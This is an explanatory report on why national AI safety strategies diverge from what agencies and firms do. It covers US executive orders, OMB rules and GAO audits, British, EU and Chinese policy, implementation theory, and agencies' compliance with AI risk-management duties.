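# Why national AI safety strategies diverge from what agencies and firms actually do

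## What do national AI safety strategies ask for, and of whom?

A national AI safety strategy is the set of orders, plans, laws and agreements in which a government states what it wants done about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Departments, regulators, local councils and the companies that build AI models usually carry out these documents, rather than the people who write them. What they do often differs from what the documents call for, a difference political scientists call an implementation gap. Auditors have measured this gap most carefully in the United States, where a promise about AI licensing came under strain within ten days in June 2026.

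On 2 June President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and cybersecurity, directing several departments to work out a voluntary arrangement for developers to let the government examine their strongest models before release. The same section does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, DW reported. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, and the company had to withdraw both models from the public. Commerce lifted the controls at the end of the month, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks proactively.

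OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, and said it did so at the government's request. The administration had approved a broad launch by 8 July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that opposes the administration.

On a strict reading, Commerce broke no promise. Trump's clause limits only what officials may infer from one section of the order, and a later clause preserves every power that Congress has given a department, including export control. But a developer who read the order on 3 June would have expected to choose its own release dates, and by the end of the month the government had shaped the release of the newest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

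### The documents and whom they bind

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch, and it binds departments and agencies. It can bind a private company only if the president uses a power that Congress has already granted. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that Trump could not lawfully have created a licence in the June order because he invoked no statute and the courts would have stopped him. President Joe Biden's order of October 2023 invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry, to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Any later president can cancel an order with a signature.

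Orders also carry standard closing clauses that weaken them. The June 2026 order creates no right that anyone could enforce in court, and agencies must carry it out only as far as Congress has provided money. The funding limit matters in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds, but that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for one in its 2027 budget.

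The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews agencies' budgets, issues memoranda that rank below the order and turn its general instructions into specific duties with deadlines. OMB is the main coordinating office for AI in the federal government, so it passes the strategy to agencies and checks on them. Its memoranda bind agencies and affect companies only through the terms on which agencies buy from them.

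A statute is harder to undo, since only Congress can repeal it, and it can place duties directly on private companies. So far Congress has made little use of its power to impose such duties. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), identifies five statutes that create federal AI duties. They cover research, training, agencies' own use of AI and subsidies for chip factories. None sets a safety standard that developers' models must meet.

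An action plan is weaker than any of these. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 consists of recommended steps, and an agency that ignores one breaks no rule. The voluntary commitment is the weakest in law. It is a public promise by a company to a government, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Six American firms signed a set of these at the White House on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). Many developers have also written a safety framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. It found that most management of AI risk was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law.

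### From the White House to the firm

Usually, the president or Congress sets an aim, OMB writes the guidance, each agency draws up its own plan or policy under a chief AI officer, and the agency's staff and suppliers then change what they do. GAO counted 94 AI requirements with government-wide effect in force in July 2025. Some apply to a single body. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, must maintain a risk management framework for AI. Others apply to agencies generally, such as the requirement to publish a list of their AI uses every year. Ten oversight and advisory groups also have some role. OMB officials declined to meet GAO's auditors for the review.

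Each body waits for the one above it, so a delay at the top holds up everyone below. GAO reported in December 2023 that OMB had not yet written its required guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI. Agencies had to draw up plans consistent with that guidance, so they could not do so until OMB issued it in March 2024. A count of missing plans in 2023 would have made many agencies look noncompliant when they had no guidance to follow.

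The June 2026 order takes a different route, starting with agencies and ending with firms. Trump gave the Treasury and the departments that house the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and to set a score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST. The NSA's director decides which models qualify. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. The order does not require developers to do any of this.

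### The American documents since 2019

| Date | Document | What the government wanted | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Executive Order 13859 (Trump) | More AI research, better coordinated | Still a source of agency duties in GAO's 2025 review |
| December 2020 | Executive Order 13960 (Trump) | Common principles for agencies' own use of AI | Still a source of agency duties in GAO's 2025 review |
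| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 (Biden) | More than 100 tasks for agencies; safety test results from leading developers | Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |
| March and September 2024 | Two OMB memoranda | Risk controls on agencies' use and purchase of AI | OMB replaced both in April 2025 |
| January 2025 | Executive Order 14179 (Trump) | A new action plan and new OMB memoranda | OMB and the White House delivered both by July 2025 |
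| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Recommended steps for agencies | No legal force |
| December 2025 | Order on state AI laws (Trump) | Fewer state rules on AI | Open to challenge by the states |
| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 (Trump) | Better cyber defence; voluntary early access to models | Framework reportedly complete in August, but unpublished |

The largest break came in January 2025, when Trump cancelled Biden's executive order within hours of taking office. The order was meant to coordinate the whole government's approach to safe AI. According to Loesel (2026), Trump singled out the duty to share safety tests as one of Biden's "radical" practices. An April 2025 memorandum from Trump's OMB still required agencies to have a chief AI officer and keep a list of their AI uses.

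After that the administration concentrated on speed and on keeping others from regulating. In an order of 11 December 2025, it sought to override or penalise state laws it considered burdensome, and the law firm DWT (2025) expected states to fight any concrete step to carry the order out. Then in April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. By early May the White House was reportedly preparing to vet new models. Loesel, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, observed that this looked much like what Trump had scrapped sixteen months earlier, and was arguably more intrusive. The Congressional Research Service likewise found that some tasks in the June order resemble Biden's, but that the focus had shifted from AI safety, including whether models act in line with human values, to security against cyberattack.

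That makes it awkward to measure agencies against the American strategy, because researchers have to specify which strategy they mean and as of what date.

### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain has built up expertise in AI safety before legislating. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has more than a hundred technical staff who test advanced models. Ministers have otherwise relied on five principles without statutory force: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and contestability. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), an inquiry by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concluded that the country has no legislative framework for the most advanced AI. Companies give the institute access to new models voluntarily. The inquiry listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model, require companies to report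 incidents, or halt a release.

British ministers gave several answers to this question within one autumn. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that could not agree in early October on how far rules should go or which risks they should cover. Days later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a speech promising to legislate "wherever necessary" and recalled that Parliament's early laws on child labour in factories had achieved little because the state had no inspectors to enforce them until 1833 (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan, 2026). The government then added a clause to a cybersecurity bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. By early December the business secretary,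 Jonathan Reynolds, was arguing against a British AI law because it could cut the country off from the newest models, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). The government can seek inspection powers through a cybersecurity bill while refusing to pass a dedicated AI law, but a civil servant or company trying to plan for 2027 would still struggle to say what British policy is.

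The European Union chose binding law. Its AI Act applies directly to companies in every member state. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties begin in stages. The European Commission supervises the makers of general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most other uses of AI. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems, which were due to begin in August 2026.

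At the start of 2026, China had no comprehensive AI law, but it had many narrower rules. The State Council, China's cabinet, sets the direction. Its 2017 plan aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030, and its August 2025 "AI Plus" guidance called for adoption across the economy. Regulators then write binding rules for particular uses. Under 2023 measures, a company offering a chatbot that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. A revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, adds a general commitment to monitor AI risks. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the 2023 measures regulate political content as well as technical hazards, so comparisons with Western "AI safety" are limited.

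### Four kinds of gap

The simplest kind of implementation gap occurs when nobody carries out a required task. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including OMB, to fully meet federal AI requirements. By July 2025, three agencies had carried out four recommendations in total, and the other 16 had not yet carried out theirs.

Organisations sometimes adopt a policy formally without changing their daily practice, which researchers call decoupling. GAO found a mild form of it in 2023. Most agencies had filed the required list of AI uses, about 1,200 entries in all, but some lists were incomplete or wrong. A more worrying example comes from Britain, where, under national guidance, civil servants should never put sensitive or personal data into public AI tools. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed seventeen people who make policy on AI in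 public services or work with it, and several described council staff secretly pasting confidential case notes into ChatGPT. One put council traffic to ChatGPT at well over a thousand users a month. Seventeen interviews cannot establish how common this is. Council employees are also not civil servants, so the guidance was never strictly addressed to them, although they handle some of the most sensitive records the state holds, including those of children with special needs.

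In other cases the strategy changes before anyone can finish the work. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months, and OMB's September 2024 memorandum on buying AI lasted about seven. An agency that had spent those months hiring staff and rewriting contracts could stop without disobeying anyone, but much of what was promised in the 2024 documents never happened.

Finally, an agency may impose more control than the strategy calls for. In June 2026, Commerce restricted models that the president had just said needed no licence. This kind of gap is easy to miss for anyone who looks only for neglect. It is also hard to examine, because companies can no longer rely on the written policy to know what to expect. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*, noted in mid-October that the administration had still not published its voluntary framework,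 and that outsiders did not know which models it covers.

A strategy may be too vague for anyone to fail to meet it. Trump's June order, for example, did not define the models it covered and left that to officials and a classified test. A strategy may also promise more than the state could ever deliver. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, studied the AI strategies of governments across Africa. They warn that these documents often describe visions the governments cannot carry out soon, and that the safety passages probably call for more than the responsible institutions can do. A government's failure to meet such a strategy therefore reflects the drafting as much as the officials' conduct.

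The strategy itself may also be wrong. If Trump was right that Biden's reporting rule threatened to slow innovation and hand China the lead in AI, an agency that was slow to carry it out did little harm. The export controls raise the same question of whether the government was right. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling security concerns had forced the government to act. The Center for American Progress distrusts the administration's motives, citing the administration's earlier fight with Anthropic over military contracts, but acknowledges that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

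## What does implementation research say about why policies are not carried out?

Implementation research is the branch of political science that studies what happens to a policy after a government adopts it. It took off in 1973, when Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky published *Implementation*, a book about a federal job scheme in Oakland, California, that produced almost nothing even though nearly everyone involved had supported it. In *Implementing Public Policy*, Hill and Hupe (2002) date the most intense debate in the field from 1973 to the end of the 1980s. Most of the theories that people now apply to AI policy come from those years.

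### Seventy agreements in Oakland

In 1966 the Economic Development Administration, a federal agency, announced about $23 million for Oakland. Part of the plan was to build an aircraft hangar and a terminal for a private company to lease. The company would then expand and hire minority workers. According to *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011), Congress had provided the money, local bodies seemed supportive and there was little open conflict, yet after several years almost none of the plan had been carried out. Pressman and Wildavsky, in their book on the case, blamed "prosaic and everyday" causes. Many people had to approve each step, and all of them then had to stick to what they had agreed. O'Toole doubts the book's claim to have started a new field, since scholars of public administration had long studied such problems, but he accepts that later researchers treated Oakland as the founding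 case.

Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 clearance points in the project, meaning steps at which it could not go on without someone's separate agreement. If each agreement is 95% likely and independent of the others, the chance of getting all 70 is 0.95⁷⁰, or about 3%, and the chance of getting even the first 14 is below 50%. If each is 99% likely, the chance of getting all 70 is still only about 49%.

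These figures imply that hardly any federal programme should succeed, yet plenty do. Elinor Bowen suggested in 1982 that this is because officials who get a refusal usually ask again. If each participant is 95% likely to agree to a request and officials can ask twice, the chance of agreement at each clearance point rises to 99.75% (1 − 0.05 × 0.05). The chance of clearing all 70 points is then 0.9975⁷⁰, or about 84%.

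| Chance of agreement at each try | All 70 agree, one try each | Two tries each | Three tries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Below 0.001% | 6% | 57% |
| 90% | 0.06% | 49% | 93% |
| 95% | 3% | 84% | 99% |
| 99% | 49% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Bowen suggested other tactics besides persistence. Officials can bundle several approvals into one negotiation, and ten bundles, each with a 95% chance of approval, would give a 60% chance that all are approved. They can win over some participants early so that others follow, or narrow the policy so that fewer people have to agree.

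The original calculation is pessimistic mostly because it assumes that the decisions are independent. If all 70 offices followed the same president, they would agree or refuse together, and the project's chance of clearing every point would be 95%, even though the number of clearance points and the willingness at each would be unchanged. Refusals can also spread, since an agency that sees others ignoring a duty has less reason to carry it out.

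Bowen's 84% also depends on the second request being independent of the first. An office that refused because it was busy may well agree a month later, but one that refused because it has no legal authority will refuse again. Persistence therefore helps a great deal when offices are inattentive but very little when they are opposed. If half of all refusals are firm, allowing two tries raises the project's chance from 3% to only about 16%.

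The calculation also leaves out time. Seventy consecutive approvals at three weeks each take four years, even if everyone says yes. That is closer to what happened in Oakland, where the project stalled without anyone cancelling it. Biden's AI order lasted less than fifteen months, so a task that needed 70 consecutive approvals would have had to get more than one a week.

*Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) concluded that nobody had any empirical basis for the probabilities assigned to each approval, and that the model of multiplying them together fits only one special case of how policies proceed. The basic idea, that policies needing more approvals are harder to carry out, has held up better. In the 1970s California set up commissions to protect its coast. They had all the legal authority they needed to protect scenic views, but to open beaches to the public they needed the cooperation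 of at least six other agencies, and they did much better on views. Six approvals with a 95% chance each would all come through about 74% of the time, so if the commissions fell far short on beaches, the other agencies must have been less willing than that, or slower.

A fair test would count each policy's required approvals, or clearance points, before its outcome is known, and compare policies that their participants wanted equally. If policies with more clearance points failed no more often and took no longer, the count would explain very little. Researchers would also have to count only the steps where someone can block the policy. Trump's June 2026 order on AI requires officials to consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but that is a clearance point only if the institute can block the result. The developer's consent clearly is one, because the developer can decline.

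### The view from the top

Researchers in the top-down school start with a decision, usually a law, and ask how far officials and the public acted on it and why. Paul Sabatier and Daniel Mazmanian, two of its leading figures, drew up six conditions under which a government could expect to achieve its legal objectives. Lawmakers can meet three of these in the law itself by setting clear and consistent objectives, working from a sound theory of what causes the problem, and structuring the process to encourage compliance, with few clearance points, suitable penalties and rewards, and a sympathetic agency in charge. The other three depend on later events. Officials must be committed and skilled, interest groups and political leaders must keep supporting the policy, and social and economic conditions must not change in ways that undermine it. Biden's AI order lost the support of political leaders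 when a new president cancelled it.

Sabatier (1986), in *Top-down and Bottom-up Approaches to Implementation Research*, reviewed how the six conditions had fared in 24 cases. He acknowledged that he was judging his own work, though he and Mazmanian had chosen only seven of the cases. The two most successful of the 24, the California commissions (at least in their early years) and Britain's Open University, were also the best designed. Of the six conditions, support from the agency in charge mattered most consistently. In six cases governments created a new agency to carry out the policy, and in many others they chose an existing one that favoured it. American officials could do neither when they set up extra schooling for poor children, which seriously held the programme back.

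Sabatier wrote that he and Mazmanian had been wrong to stress one of their conditions, clear and consistent objectives, because very few programmes ever have them, even after a decade. Norway's regional colleges, for example, had to serve their own districts and also fit into a national system of credits and research review. After ten years their performance was excellent on very few of these goals but satisfactory on all of them, which he considered a reasonable standard for success. By that standard, a national AI strategy can still succeed if it aims for both faster development and better security, even though the two partly conflict.

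Sabatier also found that how successful a programme appeared depended on when researchers evaluated it. Several early evaluations of the American schooling programme were damning, but its supporters used them to strengthen the law, and the programme looked considerably better after ten years. He objected that most researchers stopped after four to six years. Few American AI documents have lasted even that long, so anyone who measures compliance with them is doing so at the stage when programmes tend to look worst.

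A policy that met all the conditions in the top-down theory and still failed, or met few of them and succeeded, would be evidence against the theory. Such cases are hard to establish because a researcher who knows that a programme failed can easily decide afterwards that its officials lacked commitment. People who had not seen the results would need to score the conditions. Sabatier and Mazmanian did test their list of conditions and dropped one as a result. Most theories in this field have not been tested and revised in this way.

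### The view from the front line

Researchers in the bottom-up school begin with the people who deal with a problem every day. The best known is Michael Lipsky, whose 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy* is about teachers, police officers, social workers and others who work directly with the public and have wide discretion. They usually have too many cases and too little time, so they get by with routines and shortcuts, and their supervisors see only a fraction of what they decide. Lipsky argued that the workers' routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

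Since April 2025, US federal rules have required human oversight of high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Suppose an agency uses such a system to flag doubtful benefit claims. How much oversight there is will depend on whether a caseworker with sixty files has time to question each flag. A caseworker who accepts every flag has in effect set a policy of automatic decisions, whatever the agency's written policy is. The British council staff who pasted case notes into ChatGPT were in a similar position, with a backlog, a tool that would shorten it and nobody monitoring them.

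Lipsky's term "street-level bureaucrat" covers public employees who meet citizens, so it does not strictly apply to an engineer at an AI company who decides whether a worrying test result crosses the company's danger threshold. The comparison is still useful because the engineer also has discretion that senior people can't easily check. It is weaker on motive, because overwork is only one of several reasons an engineer might be lenient towards the employer's product.

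Benny Hjern and his colleagues in Berlin turned the bottom-up approach into a method. For a study of small businesses, they took a random sample of firms, asked managers what their main problems were and whom they contacted about them, and followed those contacts up to regional and national bodies. This method can show that a government programme mattered less than its designers believed. In the Netherlands, a study in this style found that energy policy and the price of alternative fuels did more than pollution policy to change what firms did about pollution. A top-down researcher would have had trouble seeing this because they would have started from the pollution law.

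Sabatier accepted much of the bottom-up criticism. He agreed that his own school tended to treat central decision-makers as the key actors and everyone else as an obstacle, and that it struggled where many programmes overlapped and none dominated. But he argued that Hjern took for granted what people at the bottom wanted and what resources they had. A researcher who interviewed California's coastal officials would find that most favoured environmental protection, but might never learn that the law's drafters had arranged the appointments to bring this about.

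He rejected the argument that making a policy and carrying it out are a single process. Without a decision to point to, he wrote, nobody can evaluate a policy or tell how much power civil servants have compared with elected officials. Pressman and Wildavsky had made a similar point, that implementation can't succeed or fail without a goal to judge it by. Hill and Hupe separate the question of who actually makes and carries out policy from the question of whose decisions ought to count for more. This distinction partly explains why the dispute is heated, since two researchers can agree that caseworkers remade a rule but disagree about whether that was disobedience or good sense.

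Sabatier advised using the top-down approach when one public programme dominates, or when the researcher cares only whether a particular programme worked, and the bottom-up approach when many bodies are involved and results differ from place to place. AI policy needs both approaches because a single White House office supervises how federal agencies use AI, while the safety of the models themselves depends on companies, several departments, foreign governments and customers.

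Lipsky's theory would be in doubt if caseworkers with very different workloads applied a rule in the same way, or if their routines stayed the same when their workloads changed. Hjern's method is harder to refute because he offered no theory of why people act as they do. Evidence could show that a network map is incomplete, but it wouldn't count against the method.

### Ambiguity and conflict

In 1995 the political scientist Richard Matland proposed that each school was describing different policies. He sorted policies by ambiguity, meaning how unclear their goals or methods are, and by conflict. A policy has high conflict when two or more organisations think it affects their interests and disagree about it, according to the definition quoted in *A qualitative exploration of pharmacovigilance policy implementation in Jordan, Oman, and Kuwait*. Combining high and low values of each gives four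 types of implementation.

| Type | Ambiguity | Conflict | What decides the outcome | An AI duty of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Low | Low | Resources | Agencies must appoint a chief AI officer |
| Political | Low | High | Power | Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models |
| Experimental | High | Low | Local conditions and who takes part | Agencies must list their uses of AI |
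| Symbolic | High | High | The strength of local coalitions | Developers are asked to give the government early access to models |

Smallpox eradication is the usual example of administrative implementation. Everyone knew what to do and hardly anyone objected, so success depended on money, staff and vaccine. Appointing a chief AI officer is similar because the requirement is clear and the appointment alone has little effect on other managers. If the officer gained the power to shut down their projects, many would object, and implementation would become political.

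The June 2026 export control order was clear about which models it covered and whose access had to stop, and it conflicted with Anthropic's interest in selling those models. Matland's theory implies that power should decide such a case, and it did, since the Commerce Department had legal authority and Anthropic complied. Biden's requirement that developers report their safety tests was also fairly specific and contested, and its opponents abolished it after winning the presidency.

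The duty to list AI uses was too vague in 2022 to count as administrative, even though the list looks like simple paperwork. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, found that vague mandates had made it harder for agencies to comply with three federal AI laws. They recommended that central instructions specify which agencies must comply, which applications count as AI and how to interpret an agency's failure to respond. Few people objected to the list. When a duty is vague and there is little conflict over it, Matland would expect results to differ from agency to agency, and Lawrence and colleagues found inconsistent efforts even among agencies that had complied. *Walking the tightrope*, a study of Swedish social care, puts a national policy on evidence-based practice in the same category, because the policy's goals and methods were vague, few people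 disputed it and local politicians could shape what it became.

Clearer definitions would move the list of AI uses towards the administrative type, but writing them can cause conflict. New York City's task force on automated decision systems split largely because its members could not agree on what such a system was. Vague wording lets people with different aims support the same policy, and they discover their disagreement only when someone has to apply it.

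Early access for the government belongs in Matland's symbolic type because the June order was vague about which models it covered and affected the interests of developers, the security agencies and opponents of licensing. Matland expected results in such cases to vary with the strength of the coalition in each place. For AI, a "place" would be a company, so a developer with strong allies in the administration might get quite different terms from one without them. If the classified test produces a definite score that everyone accepts, most of the ambiguity will disappear and power will decide the outcome.

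These placings are judgements, so someone could move a duty to another box whenever the theory's predictions failed. To prevent this, people who did not know the results would have to rate each duty for ambiguity and conflict. Researchers could then check whether well-funded agencies appointed their AI officers sooner than poorly funded ones. If they did not, and the same thing happened with other clear, uncontroversial duties, Matland would be wrong about the administrative type. In 2005, Sabatier thought that theoretical work on implementation had stalled in the late 1980s and that Matland, among others, had failed to revive it. Researchers still use the grid, however. *What determines the success or failure of policy experiments* uses it to study health reform pilots in China.

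### Adopting a policy without practising it

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan suggested in 1977 that organisations may have good reasons to keep the gap, which the theories above treat as a failure. A school, hospital or government department needs outsiders to regard it as properly run, because its money and authority depend on that. So it adopts the offices, plans and procedures that outsiders expect. Some of these get in the way of the daily work. Managers therefore let formal procedures and daily work diverge, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers also avoid inspecting too closely and trust that staff are acting in good faith. For example, an agency might announce that it has appointed a chief AI officer but never let the officer see a project before launch.

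In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell added a second form of decoupling to the familiar one, which they called policy-practice decoupling and in which an organisation adopts a rule but doesn't follow it. In the second form, means-ends decoupling, the organisation follows the rule faithfully, but the rule does little to achieve its purpose. They argued that means-ends decoupling was becoming more common because audits and public reporting make it harder to ignore a rule openly. A department that has to report each year on its AI systems may produce complete and accurate reports that no one uses to fix a system. Likewise, a company could run every safety test it promised and still miss a danger that the tests don't measure.

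Brian Hogwood and Lewis Gunn drew a similar, older distinction, which *Policy implementation and financial incentives for nurses in South Africa* applies to nurses' pay. They separated non-implementation, in which officials do not put a policy into effect as intended, from unsuccessful implementation, in which officials carry it out fully but it doesn't produce the intended result. Non-implementation includes cases where officials tried hard but met obstacles they could not overcome, whereas Meyer and Rowan were describing organisations that gain from appearing to comply.

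If an agency starts following its AI rules once it gets money and trained staff, the problem was probably a lack of capacity. Meyer and Rowan's explanation fits better if the agency still falls short after the money arrives, and if it performs the duties outsiders can see, such as publishing a plan, but neglects those they can't, such as monitoring a system after launch. Equal neglect of both kinds of duty would count against their explanation. Auditors who check only published documents cannot tell these cases apart.

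Means-ends decoupling is harder to detect because researchers would have to compare what happens to people when an organisation follows the rule and when it does not, and show that following it made no difference. Compliance counts don't measure harm. An agency could fill in every form correctly and still wrongly refuse someone a benefit.

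## How much have government agencies done of what they were told to do on AI?

American agencies have become much better at filing the AI documents that presidents and Congress ask for, but there is far less evidence that this has changed how they run their AI systems.

### Counting duties and plans, 2022 to 2024

In autumn 2022, Lawrence and colleagues, based mainly at Stanford, made the first systematic count. They divided the AI in Government Act of 2020 and two executive orders from Trump's first term into 45 instructions. They searched public sources for proof that officials had carried out each one, giving agencies the benefit of the doubt where the wording was ambiguous.

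Officials had verifiably carried out about 27% of the 45 duties and missed another 16%. The public record did not show whether they had carried out the remaining 58%. The paper's summary gives the confirmed share as "fewer than 40 percent", which is looser than its detailed count. Agencies did worst on the act of Congress, missing all four of its deadlines, including those for OMB's guidance on buying and using AI and for a new federal job category for AI specialists. Officials carried out some duties very late. OMB issued its memorandum on regulating AI about 16 months after the deadline.

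One of the orders told agencies with regulatory powers to publish a plan for regulating AI. Only five of 41 agencies had done so. The researchers had to estimate the total of 41 because the White House had not published a list of the agencies it meant, and a member of the responsible committee did not answer when they asked. GAO confirmed in 2023 that the White House science office had never communicated which agencies the duties covered, so some of the other 36 may not have known they had to publish a plan. The five published plans also differed greatly. The Department of Health and Human Services identified 11 laws that let it regulate AI and four actions it planned to take. The Department of Energy, which also counts as having complied, wrote "None" in every section.

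The other order required agencies to publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. The share that had not done so depends on which agencies one counts.

| Agencies counted, late 2022 | Number | Without a public inventory |
|---|---|---|
| All that the order might cover | 220 | 76% |
| Those with more than 400 staff | 125 | 62% |
| Those already known to use AI | 49 | 47% |

The last row is the fairest measure, since an agency that doesn't use AI has nothing to list. Even the published inventories were incomplete. Customs and Border Protection ran a facial recognition system at the border, with its own public website and six published privacy assessments, but the Department of Homeland Security left it out of its inventory. After the researchers released their findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies published an inventory or explained why they had none. A year later, GAO found that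 10 of 23 agencies had met all the AI requirements specific to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt.

Agencies did much better on Biden's 2023 order. GAO checked 13 of its requirements on management and hiring, all due by March 2024, and found that agencies had fully met every one. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) cites that result and also covers a government-wide requirement that each agency publish a plan for complying with OMB's new AI rules or state that it used no AI. By 20 October 2024, 30 of the 35 largest agencies had done so, though only 22 had met the September deadline.

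Wang and colleagues compare this 86% with the 12% of agencies that had published plans in 2022. The improvement is real, and the White House was paying closer attention, but the comparison overstates it. The 2022 figure covers agencies that regulate others, the 2024 figure covers the agencies with the most employees, and the two plans had different requirements. Smaller agencies were also less likely to have publicly named a chief AI officer. Of the 35 large agencies, 33 had done so, compared with 80 of all 266 that the researchers searched.

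Of the 42 agencies that filed a full plan, 37 mentioned an internal body to govern AI, and 25 had written guidance on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Only 14 mentioned safeguards for generative AI, and nine explained how those safeguards worked.

### What agencies had to do by 3 April 2026

GAO counted 94 AI requirements for agencies in July 2025, but the count does not show how many agencies had met them. New compliance plans were due on 30 September 2025, and *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump*, an article from the federal technology news site FedScoop, located only about 20. It found neither a plan nor the newly required AI strategy for nine of the two dozen largest agencies. A government shutdown explains some of the delay, and two agencies cited it.

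OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply seven minimum practices to their high-impact AI systems or stop using them. Agencies had to test each system before use, assess its impact, monitor it afterwards, train its operators and keep it under human oversight. They also had to offer affected people a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. Someone in the agency who had not helped develop the system had to review the impact assessment, and an official had to sign to accept the risk.

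OMB also gave agencies lawful ways to avoid the seven practices. It presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including hiring, medical diagnosis, police use of facial recognition and detection of benefits fraud. An official can decide that a system in one of these categories does not meet the definition of high-impact if the official notifies the chief AI officer in writing and the agency publishes a summary. Pilots are exempt if they are small and short and the chief AI officer approves them. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would increase overall risk or hinder critical work, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Intelligence agencies are exempt altogether.

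When the AI risk management deadline passed, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). It did not publish a tally for all 28, so a compliance rate can't be calculated, but the individual cases differ a great deal.

| Agency | What it did around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed systems; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
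| Labor | Listed one high-impact system and said no active high-risk system fell short |
| State | Retired one system; gave no information about appeals for its other two |
| NASA | Said its one system had proper guardrails, but had not finished the monitoring plan or independent review |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact system had not met every requirement |
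| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact systems |
| Transportation, Commerce, HHS, Justice, Homeland Security | Published no update and did not reply |

Almost no agencies used waivers. None of the plans from autumn 2025 listed an approved one. In April 2026 the Department of Energy had one, for a document search tool at Los Alamos, but didn't need it because the department had already classed the tool as not high-impact. Agencies probably have little reason to choose a waiver, which they have to renew every year, when they can relabel a system as not high-impact just once.

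Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact systems lacked some of the required information on safeguards. The figure comes from the 2025 inventories, which agencies began publishing in January 2026, so it mostly describes their progress shortly before the deadline.

### Relabelling

Brookings, a think tank, also traced individual systems from one year's inventory to the next. It matched 207 systems that agencies had flagged as risky under Biden's rules. Of these, 175 kept an equivalent label under Trump's rules and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement systems at the Justice Department. Eight other systems gained the label. The high share that kept it is evidence against the idea that agencies used the change of president to escape the rules on a large scale.

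The share of AI uses classed as high-impact varies by department. In the 2025 inventories, Veterans Affairs gave 59% of its uses that label and Justice 36%. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* reports that HHS applied it to two of nearly 450. One HHS tool that lost its earlier safety label extracts parents' details from notices about children whom border officials have separated from them. HHS reasoned that the tool only extracts data and that nobody relies on its output as the principal basis for a decision. That may be correct, but if the tool misses a detail, a caseworker may not know to look for it.

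Across government, agencies ruled that 110 AI uses were not high-impact even though OMB presumes that uses in their categories are, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many gave the same reason as HHS. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on Biden's rules, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision, and easier to tell whether it plays any part in one. But Biden's rules also used the phrase "principal basis", and Just Security found that Homeland Security was already reading it narrowly then.

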